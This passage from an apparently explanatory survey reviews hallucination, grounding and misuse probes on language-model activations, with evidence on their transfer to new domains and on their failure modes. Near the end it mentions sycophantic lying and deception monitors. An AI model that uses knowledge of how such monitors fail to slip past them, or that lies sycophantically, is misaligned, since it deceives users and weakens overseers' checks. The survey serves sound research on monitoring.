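On MuSiQue, Internal Confidence beat the other pre-answer scores with all three models tested. This is evidence against the idea that internal signals stop working once a question needs several steps. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare it on MuSiQue with methods that examine the answer. They did on TriviaQA with a 14B model, where Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for the probability of the answer itself and 0.78 for a method that compares repeated answers.

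Pre-answer scores may do well on MuSiQue partly because they detect longer questions. MuSiQue questions with more steps are usually both longer and harder. One of the rival scores adds up how unexpected each word of the question is, so it tends to rise with length. With the smallest model, it reached 0.66 on MuSiQue and 0.59 on TriviaQA. Perplexity, which averages the same probabilities over the length of the question, reached only 0.55 on MuSiQue. Internal Confidence doesn't measure length directly, but it could also benefit from the link between length and difficulty.

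Internal Confidence is calculated before the model answers, so the score for the "Superstition" prompt is the same whether the model then writes "Lula" or "Katherine". To detect the wrong name, a monitor has to read the answer or the steps leading to it.

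## Answers drawn from private documents

A customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a pair of shoes. The chatbot's language model learned nothing about this shop in training, so software searches the shop's files and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and firms use it for contracts, support tickets and internal policies.

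A probe that mostly detects recall can do well on trivia, but when the answer is in a private document, recall can cause the error. For example, a model asked about one shop's return policy has seen thousands of other shops' policies and may give their usual terms instead.

### True answers and grounded answers

Suppose a shop cut its return period last year from 30 days, which is what most shops allow, to 14 days. An answer about the return period is true if it matches the current policy, and grounded if the passages in the prompt support it.

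| Passage in the prompt | Model's answer | True? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (14 days) | 14 days | yes | yes |
| Current policy (14 days) | 30 days | no | no |
| Old policy (30 days) | 30 days | no | yes |
| Delivery charges only | 14 days | yes | no |

Suppose the current policy says 14 days. A model that is given this policy and answers "30 days" has probably fallen back on the industry norm. A model that is given a page about delivery charges instead and answers "14 days" has guessed correctly. A grounding monitor should flag both answers.

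The monitor should not flag the answer based on the old policy. The customer gets the wrong information, but the model followed its instructions, so its internal state may look normal. The shop has to prevent this error by keeping outdated files out of the search.

A lucky guess is worth flagging because staff can't check an answer that has no source. According to *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a test built on a criminal law manual, groundedness matters at least as much as correctness in legal work.

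The error rate can change several times over depending on what counts as an error. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. On the data protection questions, 36% of answers from one system using GPT-5 contained such a claim, but only 5% contained a contradicted one. This split is only a rough guide, because for four of the eight systems, the civil code results list more answers with contradicted claims than answers with either kind of faulty claim, which is impossible if both counts used the same labels.

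Even a search that finds the right document may not supply the needed fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) examined 6,401 reasoning steps on MuSiQue questions. In 31% of the steps, the search missed the right passage. In another 27%, it found the passage, but a language model judged that the retrieved text didn't answer the question for that step. That share fell to about 9% under a stricter rule for matching passages to steps.

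### Four kinds of statement

A single reply can also mix statements that need different checks. Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUCINOT*, divide the statements in enterprise answers into four kinds. The researchers work for AIMon Labs, which sells hallucination-detection tools. Applied to the shop, their division looks like this:

| Statement | Kind | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
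| "You have 14 days to return the shoes." | Context | The passages in the prompt |
| "That's two weeks." | Common knowledge | Widely accepted facts |
| "Our Leeds store also takes returns." | Enterprise knowledge | Company records that aren't in the prompt |
| "Happy to help!" | Innocuous | Nothing |

A strict grounding monitor might flag everything except the first statement. If it did so on every reply, staff would soon ignore it.

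The statement about the Leeds store is the hardest to check, because the evidence is in neither the prompt nor public sources. Paudel and colleagues suggest further training the model underlying their detector, HDM-2, on the company's own documents. The company would presumably have to repeat this training as its policies changed. They tested HDM-2 only on context and common knowledge, although they list it as covering enterprise knowledge when comparing it with other methods.

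### Attention to the supplied text

One way to detect ungrounded answers is to measure whether the model is drawing on the document or on the words it has already written. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculated this for every attention head each time the model wrote a token:

lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

C is the head's average attention weight on each token of the supplied text, and N is its average weight on each token of the answer so far. Suppose the supplied text has 400 tokens and the answer has 10. If a head puts 98% of its attention on the supplied text, C is 0.00245, N is 0.002 and the ratio C/(C + N) is 0.55. If it puts 90% there, the ratio is 0.18. The ratio also depends on the length of the supplied text, since the same 98% spread over 4,000 tokens gives 0.11.

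Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token yields 1,024 ratios. The researchers averaged them over a stretch of text and trained a linear classifier on the result. These are the AUROCs after training on questions with supplied passages:

| Classifier input | Questions, marked passages | Summaries, marked passages | Questions, 8-token windows | Summaries, 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
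| Lookback ratios | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

In marked passages, an annotator has already separated the hallucinated stretches from the sound ones. A working monitor doesn't have those marks, so the 8-token windows are a more realistic test. On windows, lookback ratios transfer to a new task better than hidden states do, but their score of 0.66 is still weak. Training on summaries and testing on questions gave almost the same result, with 0.66 for the ratios and 0.59 for the hidden states.

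Researchers still use these ratios, for example in *LEMON* (2026), which monitors models through their attention maps. But a high ratio shows only that the model attended to the supplied text. It may have attended to the wrong paragraph or to an outdated policy. Chuang and colleagues limited their study to cases where the supplied text contains the correct facts.

### ReDeEP

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure both what the model takes from the document and what it adds from memory. It starts from the two main parts of each layer, attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Some attention heads, called copying heads, tend to carry information over unchanged. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of what the model learned in training.

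For each token of the answer, the method works as follows:

1. For each selected copying head, find the 10% of tokens in the supplied text that receive the most attention.
2. Average the final-layer hidden states of those tokens, and calculate the cosine similarity between that average and the hidden state of the answer token. This is the external context score, E. It is high if the answer token is close in meaning to the text the head attended to.
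3. For each selected feed-forward block, convert the hidden states just before and just after the block into probabilities for the next token. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities is the parametric knowledge score, P. It is high if the block changed the prediction a lot.
4. Combine the scores:

risk score = α × (sum of P) − β × (sum of E)

The weights α and β are positive, and the answer's score is the average of its token scores. A second version does similar calculations on chunks of text instead of single tokens.

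Suppose the model is about to write the number of days. Before a feed-forward block, it gives "14" a probability of 70% and "30" a probability of 30%. If the block reverses those probabilities, P is 0.12 and the risk score rises. P would also be 0.12 if the block changed a 70% preference for "30" into a 70% preference for "14". The score measures how much the block changed the prediction, not whether the change was toward the correct answer.

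Sun and colleagues compared truthful and hallucinated RAGTruth answers on Llama-2-7B. The external context score was higher for truthful answers in 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads, and the later feed-forward blocks had higher parametric scores for hallucinated answers. Task type could explain part of both differences, since it also accounts for much of ReDeEP's detection score on this dataset.

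A separate test gives better evidence for the mechanism. The researchers added noise to the attention of copying heads and amplified the feed-forward blocks they had linked to hallucination. Both changes lowered the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and blocks did. They also found that the model failed to attend to the right information less often than it attended to it and then lost it. If so, the lookback ratio would miss many errors, because it measures only attention.

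ReDeEP's settings have to suit the data, so it can be unreliable as a detector even though there is evidence for its mechanism. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another set of document-based tasks, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Like Lookback Lens, ReDeEP also relies on the retrieved text being accurate and relevant.

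### A second model as the reader

Lookback Lens and ReDeEP both need the internals of the model that writes the answer, so neither works with closed commercial models. A firm that runs its own model has to rebuild the monitor whenever it changes models.

*Grounding Probes*, published in October 2026, describes a way around this. A second model, the observer, reads the supplied passages, the question and the finished answer as ordinary text in a single pass, without generating any text. The method averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, compresses the average to 512 numbers and passes them to a linear probe. It needs only the answer's text from the model that wrote it, so it can check answers from any model, including closed ones.

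The firm still has to run the observer itself, and each probe works with only one observer. The method also provides no information about how the original model produced the answer. It can detect that "30 days" doesn't match the passage, but not whether the model was recalling the industry norm or guessing.

The idea has precedents. HDM-2 used a second model's hidden states to check common knowledge, and *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) appeared a few months before this work.

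The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth answers and tested it on 2,700 others. Its AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3B observer to 0.894 with a 14B one. The table compares the 14B version with LettuceDetect, a detector that uses only text and was trained on the same dataset:

| Answers tested | Grounding probe | LettuceDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Question answering | 0.86 | 0.86 |
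| Summarization | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| All three tasks | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The overall scores are again higher than the averages for the separate tasks. The probe's clear advantage is on summaries. The two detectors seem to catch different errors, since averaging their scores raised the overall AUROC to 0.924.

Reading the observer's hidden states also worked much better than asking it whether the passages supported the answer. Asking gave AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73, but the researchers tried only one prompt, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

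In another comparison relevant to probes trained on trivia, the researchers trained probes on a much larger set of question-and-answer pairs, labelled for correctness and without documents. These probes scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. They differed from the main probes in other ways too, but after allowing for the largest difference, training on grounded answers still added 0.08 to 0.21. Labels that match the task seem more useful for training than a larger number of labels that don't.

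The probe should work reasonably well on answers from a new model. When the researchers left one of the six models in RAGTruth out of the training data, its score fell by at most about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

Changing the dataset had a less predictable effect. On HaluEval, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summarization. The default threshold suits RAGTruth, where 35% of the test answers contain hallucinations, but it works much worse on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where only about 10% do.

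The tests used only English text, and the researchers make no claim about specialist domains such as medicine, law and finance.

### When the supplied text is wrong

Outdated or false documents are a problem for uncertainty measures as well as grounding monitors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026, AAAI) took 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible false information. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one.

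When given misleading passages, the models answered many questions wrongly almost every time. Each of the three models had questions it mostly got right with no passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one. On those questions, its uncertainty stayed low or fell, though it should have risen if the conflict between memory and document had produced doubt.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden" when asked who the US president was, which was correct when the model was trained. The first token of that answer had a raw score of 31. After reading that someone called Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the model switched to that name, and the first token had a score of 45.

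The uncertainty measure uses these raw scores to estimate how much evidence the model has for its next token. The researchers averaged it over the most confident tokens in each answer, which may not be the tokens that contained the false information. The result shows that the model was very confident about parts of its misled answers, but not necessarily about the error.

From a firm's point of view, the models may have done nothing wrong. Their answers were false, but they followed the document, which is what the shop wants its chatbot to do when its return policy differs from the industry norm. A monitor that flagged every conflict between a model's memory and a document would also flag correct answers about the shop's 14-day policy.

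Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers on hidden states, giving priority to the tokens where the model was most or least certain. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the three models:

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.55–0.60 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Classifier on averaged hidden states | 0.73–0.76 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.70–0.83 |

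The classifiers clearly beat token probability on TruthfulQA but only barely on TriviaQA. The model answered these questions without any supplied passage, so the scores don't show that hidden states can reveal when a false document has misled it.

### Tests on legal, medical and financial data

Moving a trivia-trained detector to specialist material can remove most of its value. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested detectors that use a small number of individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. Their average AUROCs across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were:

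| Test material | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the same material |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Legal rulings | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| School science | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Vulnerabilities in code | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Retraining recovered most of the loss except on code. But these datasets differ in task as well as subject. The legal task is to identify what a court decided, and the financial task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, so neither resembles a trivia question. Some of the test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

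Detectors without access to a model's internals show a similar gap. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a text-only detector scored 0.977 on HaluEval. On scientific claims, the best score was 0.808, even with a model trained on biomedical text and fine-tuned for the task. The HaluEval score overstates the detector's ability, because a simple comparison of wording does about as well on that benchmark.

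A medical study separates the effects of subject, style and dataset. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on 400 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change from the training data | Average drop in AUROC |
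|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Different writing style | 0.10 |
| Questions from MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam | 0.21 |

The probe performed almost as well on a new medical specialty, but its performance could drop sharply on a different set of exam questions, even within medicine. The researchers rewrote the Indian questions in the style of the American ones and found that style didn't explain the drop. They conclude that the probe depends partly on how a dataset was built, as well as on medical knowledge. Among the writing styles, the abbreviated language of clinical notes caused the largest drop, which suggests that the probe may work less well on patient records.

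The probes did no better than asking the model whether the answer was correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. The models also had no documents to consult, so the study tests whether answers are true rather than whether documents support them.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) is the closest match to office work and uses questions about real company filings. A typical question requires finding two or three figures in a table and calculating a growth rate or a ratio. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters wrote out their reasoning, and a linear probe on the average of the hidden states over the whole response reached an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.79. A probe on a copy of one model with random weights still scored 0.63 from surface features of the text, so the real gain is smaller than a comparison with chance (0.5) suggests.

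The probe was most useful on confident answers, which Wang defined as those where eight further attempts all gave the same result. On FinQA, the larger of the two datasets, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong. Across all the confident answers, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.77, while the best signal from the model's output scored 0.55 to 0.62. A probe that ran before the model wrote anything did nearly as well, at 0.70 to 0.73, so most of this advantage came from the question and the document rather than the answer.

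The probe also detected errors that a check against the document could miss. In the most common kind of confident error, the model copied the right figures from the filing but used them in the wrong calculation. The probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 on these errors, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for a classifier that combined the output signals.

If staff could review only 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, they would find 45% of its errors by choosing answers with the probe, 37% by asking the model whether each answer was true, and 20% by choosing at random. With Llama-3.1-8B, they would find 38% with the probe and 36% by asking the model, so the probe's advantage over asking would shrink from 8 percentage points to 2.

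A probe trained on one of the two financial datasets lost 0.07 to 0.16 when tested on the other, and usually did worse there than the model's own output signals. The filings are public, and the FinQA ones date from 1999 to 2019, so the models may have seen some in training. A firm's unpublished accounts would be a harder test.

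## How activations change between training and use

A probe scores a hidden state h as w·h + b. The weights w and the constant b stay fixed after training, but h still varies with the topic, the length and format of the text, and the wording of the prompt. A monitor trained on trivia and then used on contracts therefore applies the same w and b to hidden states unlike any in its training data.

This can cause three kinds of failure, each of which needs a different repair. All the scores can shift together, which puts the threshold in the wrong place. Averaging over a long text can hide the signal from a few revealing tokens. The direction that separates right answers from wrong ones can also change, so that the monitor ranks answers badly.

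### When all the scores move

Suppose a monitor's scores, before the sigmoid, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for wrong answers and −1 for correct ones. The AUROC is then 0.92. At a threshold of 0.28, the monitor catches 76% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers.

A firm then uses the monitor on a new kind of document, which adds the same vector d to every hidden state. The new score is w·(h + d) + b, which equals the old score plus w·d. If w·d is 1.5, the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 59%. Raising the threshold to 1.78 restores the original performance.

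A downward shift is easier to overlook. If every score falls by 1.5, recall drops to 22% and false alarms almost disappear. When a fifth of the answers are wrong, the monitor flags 5% of all answers instead of 23%, and the operator might see the drop as an improvement.

A single new threshold works only if the scores have shifted by the same amount on all the text. A general chatbot answers questions on many topics, and each topic can shift the scores differently. The AUROC then falls too, because correct answers on one topic can score higher than wrong answers on another.

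Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ready-made answers to multiplication problems, questions about historical dates, and questions about how often a word appears in a list. To create errors, they changed the number in the answer. They didn't train a probe, but calculated statistics directly from the model's internals, including one called the Hidden Score:

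Hidden Score = (1/m) × log det(HHᵀ)

H is a table with one row for each of the m tokens' hidden states. The score is higher when the hidden states are more spread out. Matrix entropy is another measure of spread, and the Attention Score measures how much each token attends to itself. The AUROCs for the largest errors were:

| Statistic | Maths | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
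| Hidden Score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention Score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Differences between topics can account for the whole drop in the Hidden Score. If the topics are equally common, a third of the pairs of wrong and right answers come from the same topic, where the average AUROC is 0.71. If the topics' scores also don't overlap, the topic alone decides which answer scores higher in the other two thirds, and the result there is no better than chance. The combined AUROC would then be 0.57, the same as the measured one. This is a rough check, because each figure in the table comes from whichever layer worked best. In slides about the work, Yeats and colleagues also conclude that the change of topic outweighs the difference between right and wrong answers.

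Mixing tasks had the opposite effect on RAGTruth, because one of its tasks had far more errors than the others. In the test by Yeats and colleagues, every topic had both right and wrong versions of its answers, so recognising the topic did not help.

To reduce the effect of topic, they compared each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, calculated the statistic for each copy, and measured how many standard deviations the original was from the copies' average. For the smallest errors, this raised the Hidden Score's AUROC on the three topics together from 0.56 to 0.96.

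That is higher than the 0.88 it reached on maths alone, so the method does more than cancel out differences between topics. It also gives the model nearby alternatives, one of which may be the right answer. It requires six extra model runs per answer, and someone has to decide what counts as a nearby alternative, which is easy for a number but much harder for a contract clause.

### When a long text hides the signal

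Many monitors average a score over all the tokens in a text. Suppose ten tokens score +6 because they contain a false claim, and all the others score −0.2. The average is +0.42 in a text of 100 tokens and −0.19 in a text of 10,000. With a threshold of zero, the monitor flags the short text and misses the long one, although the ten tokens score the same in both.

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from probes that detect misuse by the user rather than errors by the model, but have to combine token scores in the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to flag prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. To build long test prompts, the researchers placed attack requests before, after or between large bodies of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

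They compared several ways of combining the tokens. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token:

score = Σ exp(q·y)(v·y) / Σ exp(q·y)

Here y is a token's hidden state after a small neural network has processed it, q determines the token's weight, and v determines its score. The full probe adds up several such terms, called heads, each with its own q and v. MultiMax drops the weights and uses only each head's highest-scoring token. The probe the researchers selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average of the scores in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

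| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

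Attention pooling can learn to favour the important tokens, but long texts still dilute them because every other token gets some weight. If each of ten important tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one (e^5 ≈ 148), together they hold 94% of the weight in a 100-token text, 13% in a 10,000-token text and 0.15% in a million-token text.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but causes more false alarms, because a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by luck. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one exceeds 3 is 7% in 100 tokens and 99.9% in 10,000. One 20-head version of MultiMax raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

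Averaging a probe's scores over ten-token windows dampens isolated high scores but preserves sustained ones. One token at +6 among nine at −0.2 gives an average of only 0.42, while ten neighbouring tokens at +6 give an average of 6. Kramár and colleagues trained the windowed probe only on shorter prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts gave slightly better results but cost 22 times as much.

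A wrong figure in a long report is a similar problem, so these methods might also help error monitors, but the evidence is mixed. Srey and colleagues tested dilution on Gemma-3-12B's written reasoning about yes/no questions. When they averaged only over the final answer's tokens, some probes on hidden states improved, but several probes on token probabilities got much worse.

In the same study, deleting sentences that added nothing to the reasoning and running the shortened text through the model again changed the results more than leaving their hidden states out of the average. This makes sense because each hidden state already contains information from earlier tokens. Better pooling therefore can't undo all the effects of a long text.

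### When the separating direction changes

In the bell-curve example, the average wrong answer scores 2 points higher than the average right one. If this gap shrinks to 0.5 on new material, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.64. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor catches 22% of errors, down from 76%. Changing the threshold can trade missed errors for false alarms, but it can't improve the ranking.

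The model's hidden states may still separate right and wrong answers just as well, but along a different direction. If that direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the gap along w becomes 2 cos θ. A turn of about 76 degrees reduces the gap to 0.5, and a turn of more than 90 degrees makes the monitor rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. A new probe trained on the new material could get back to 0.92, but it would need labelled examples. Srey and colleagues found that about 128 to 256 examples gave most of the benefit on their datasets.

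In 2024, Orgad and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one dataset worked on others, using ten datasets that included trivia, maths, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. The probes rarely outperformed a simple measure based on the model's output scores for the words of the answer, which weakens the case for a shared truth signal even though most of the probes' scores were above 0.5. Like OpenHalDet, the study also gave credit to probes that ranked answers backwards, which a monitor in use can't rely on.

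Probes transferred reasonably well only between tasks that need similar skills. They transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, which all depend on recalling facts, and also among common-sense tasks. So a trivia probe doesn't necessarily fail on multi-hop questions, especially when the model answers both from memory.

Dubanowska and colleagues found almost no transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD, even though both involve answering questions from a supplied passage. With Llama-2-7B, a linear probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, and SAPLMA scored 0.55. A linear probe trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.69, so the hidden states contained a usable signal. In the other direction, linear probes trained on SQuAD scored 0.45 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B and 0.54 with Llama-3-8B.

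ReDeEP had the best transfer score, 0.59 on SQuAD with Llama-3-8B. But it also scored 0.59 with settings tuned on SQuAD, so it had little performance to lose in transfer.

Differences in hidden states may not fully explain these failures. Human annotators marked unsupported words in the RAGTruth answers, while a language model compared the SQuAD answers with reference answers. A probe trained on one dataset was therefore also tested against a different definition of an error on the other.

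### Transfer within and between tasks

Srey and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on the type of task, using seven datasets in three groups. TriviaQA, PopQA and SciQ (science questions) have short answers, BoolQ and StrategyQA have yes-or-no answers, and ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice. For example, they might train a probe on TriviaQA, then test it on SciQ for same-task transfer and on ARC for cross-task transfer.

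They used linear probes throughout this comparison but varied the signals the probes received:

| Signal | In-domain | Same task, new dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The in-domain column averages five models, while the other two cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between columns mean little. Still, the first three signals perform about as well on a new dataset if the task stays the same, but lose most of their value on a new task.

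Lookback ratios, which compare attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far, fall the furthest, possibly because they depend on the form of the answer. A model may divide its attention differently when it writes "B" than when it writes a person's name.

Internal Variance combines three numbers. The first two measure how much the hidden state varies in direction and spread from layer to layer. The third is the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread across many words. Internal Variance's score drops by almost nothing on a different task, although it starts lower. It was also the best calibrated signal in the in-domain tests, where its probabilities were off by about 0.15 on average, compared with 0.22 for the last token's hidden state.

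Someone choosing a monitor from the first column would pick one of the signals that do worst on a different task.

### Why simpler probes can transfer better

A hidden state contains information about a text's topic, format and style as well as its correctness. A probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, and Srey and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training answers from each dataset. With more weights than answers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Many directions therefore fit the training data equally well, and some rely on quirks of the dataset.

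A probe trained on three summary numbers is much less able to do this. For example, it can't learn that chemistry questions tend to get wrong answers unless those questions happen to change one of the numbers. But it also loses useful details, which explains its lower in-domain score.

More flexible probes can do worse on new kinds of text. Srey and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small neural network on 128 labelled claims from biographies that Qwen3-8B had written. On other claims of the same kind, the neural network scored 0.74 and the linear probe 0.72. On eight other sets of texts, covering subjects such as cities and films, the neural network averaged 0.57 and the linear probe 0.61.

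The method used to fit a linear probe also affects how well it works on unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues, who trained probes on a varied collection of more than 40 datasets, compared logistic regression with a cruder method that subtracts one group's average hidden state from the other's. With Llama-2-7B, logistic regression was 79% accurate when its training data included the test datasets and 69% accurate on unfamiliar tasks, while the cruder method fell only from 72% to 70%. With Mistral-7B, the cruder method was 77% accurate on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 72% for logistic regression.

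But a probe can be too simple to transfer reliably between datasets. Srey and colleagues also tested probes on a single number, such as one measure of variation between layers. Such a probe can learn only a threshold and whether a high value means the answer is right or wrong. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite rules and ranked the same answers in nearly reversed order. A few of these single-number probes did better on a new dataset than on their training dataset, apparently because their rule happened to suit the new one.

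The advantage of compressed signals is also smaller on longer, more open-ended answers. Srey and colleagues trained probes on the seven short-answer datasets and tested them on individual claims in longer texts. Probes on compressed signals were among the best methods for Qwen3-8B, but for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, methods that need no training were often as good or better. Even with Qwen, the entropy of the model's word probabilities, which requires no labelled examples, had an average AUROC of 0.68. A firm would need to check that a probe outperforms this entropy measure on the firm's own material.

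### Is there one general truth direction?

If a single direction in the hidden states separated true from false on every topic and task, a designer could find it once and use it everywhere. The failure of probes to transfer between datasets suggests that no such direction exists. But one may exist that probes trained on a single dataset miss, because cues specific to that dataset are easier to learn.

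Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks generally rose as they trained on more kinds of task. The number of examples mattered much less, since ten from each dataset worked about as well as 800. A direction that depended on the quirks of each dataset should not improve on unfamiliar tasks.

The researchers' best probe for Llama-2-7B was right 70% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 65% for asking the model whether the answer was correct. With the 13B version, the probe's lead was only about one percentage point. The researchers took many of the wrong answers in these tests from multiple-choice options or had another model write them, so the results may not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

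SAPLMA's failure on statements containing "not" offers another test. A probe that only detected whether two names belong together would rate both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the weakness lies in the language model more than in the probe. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements:

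| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so some of these successes may be too weak to be useful.

With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked to some degree on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam questions and trivia, and on questions and summaries based on a supplied text. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they beat probes trained on MMLU itself. A likely reason is that short, clear statements give the probe fewer distracting cues to learn.

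The trivia test is the closest to how a firm would use a monitor, because the model wrote its own answers. Before filtering, 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all answers, and 64% of those were correct, so it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The direction carries over from simple statements to trivia, but the monitor still misses most errors.

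Changing only the prompt can also change the direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on the same task with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct. For some fact-recall tasks, the two probes' weights were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers.

That result alone doesn't prove that the probes would disagree. Two probes whose weights are at right angles can still rank texts identically if each uses a different number in the hidden state and those two numbers always rise and fall together. But the study also tested transfer directly, and performance dropped sharply in some layers for two of the factual tasks and by a large, consistent margin for three others. Arithmetic probes lost less. A firm that rewrites its chatbot's instructions could therefore weaken its monitor without changing the model or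 the documents.

PRISM, which had the best HotpotQA score for Llama-3.1-8B in the OpenHalDet results shown earlier, is designed to use this sensitivity. In *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) look for prompts that make the difference between true and false text clearer and more consistent across domains. The prompt is meant to focus the model's processing on whether the text is true, so that differences in topic matter less. They report that adding such prompts to existing detectors trained on only one domain significantly improved transfer to new domains. The same prompt would have to accompany the text in training and in use, since a change in wording could move the direction again.

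*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and specialised directions exist side by side, which would make the opposing results easier to reconcile. The study covers five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. By removing directions from the hidden states one at a time, the researchers found some that worked in every domain, some in a few, and some in only one. A probe trained on one dataset can pick up any mixture of these.

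The angle between two probes, adjusted for how the hidden states vary, almost perfectly predicted how well one would work in the other's domain (R² = 0.98). This could help a firm choose among existing probes, but the firm would still need labelled examples from its own domain to train a probe for comparison.

Linear probes in that study transferred well between most domains but failed on two kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A single probe trained on all the domains performed well again, so a shared direction existed even where probes trained on one domain had missed it. The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant had moved the activations for sycophantic lies further from those for other kinds of falsehood.

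## Why deception monitors transfer poorly between situations

Probes tend to miss some kinds of lies they weren't trained on, including sycophantic ones. Designers of deception monitors have very few examples of models misleading people without being told to, so most instruct a model to lie, train a probe on the results, and hope it also detects unprompted lies.

### Building a deception probe

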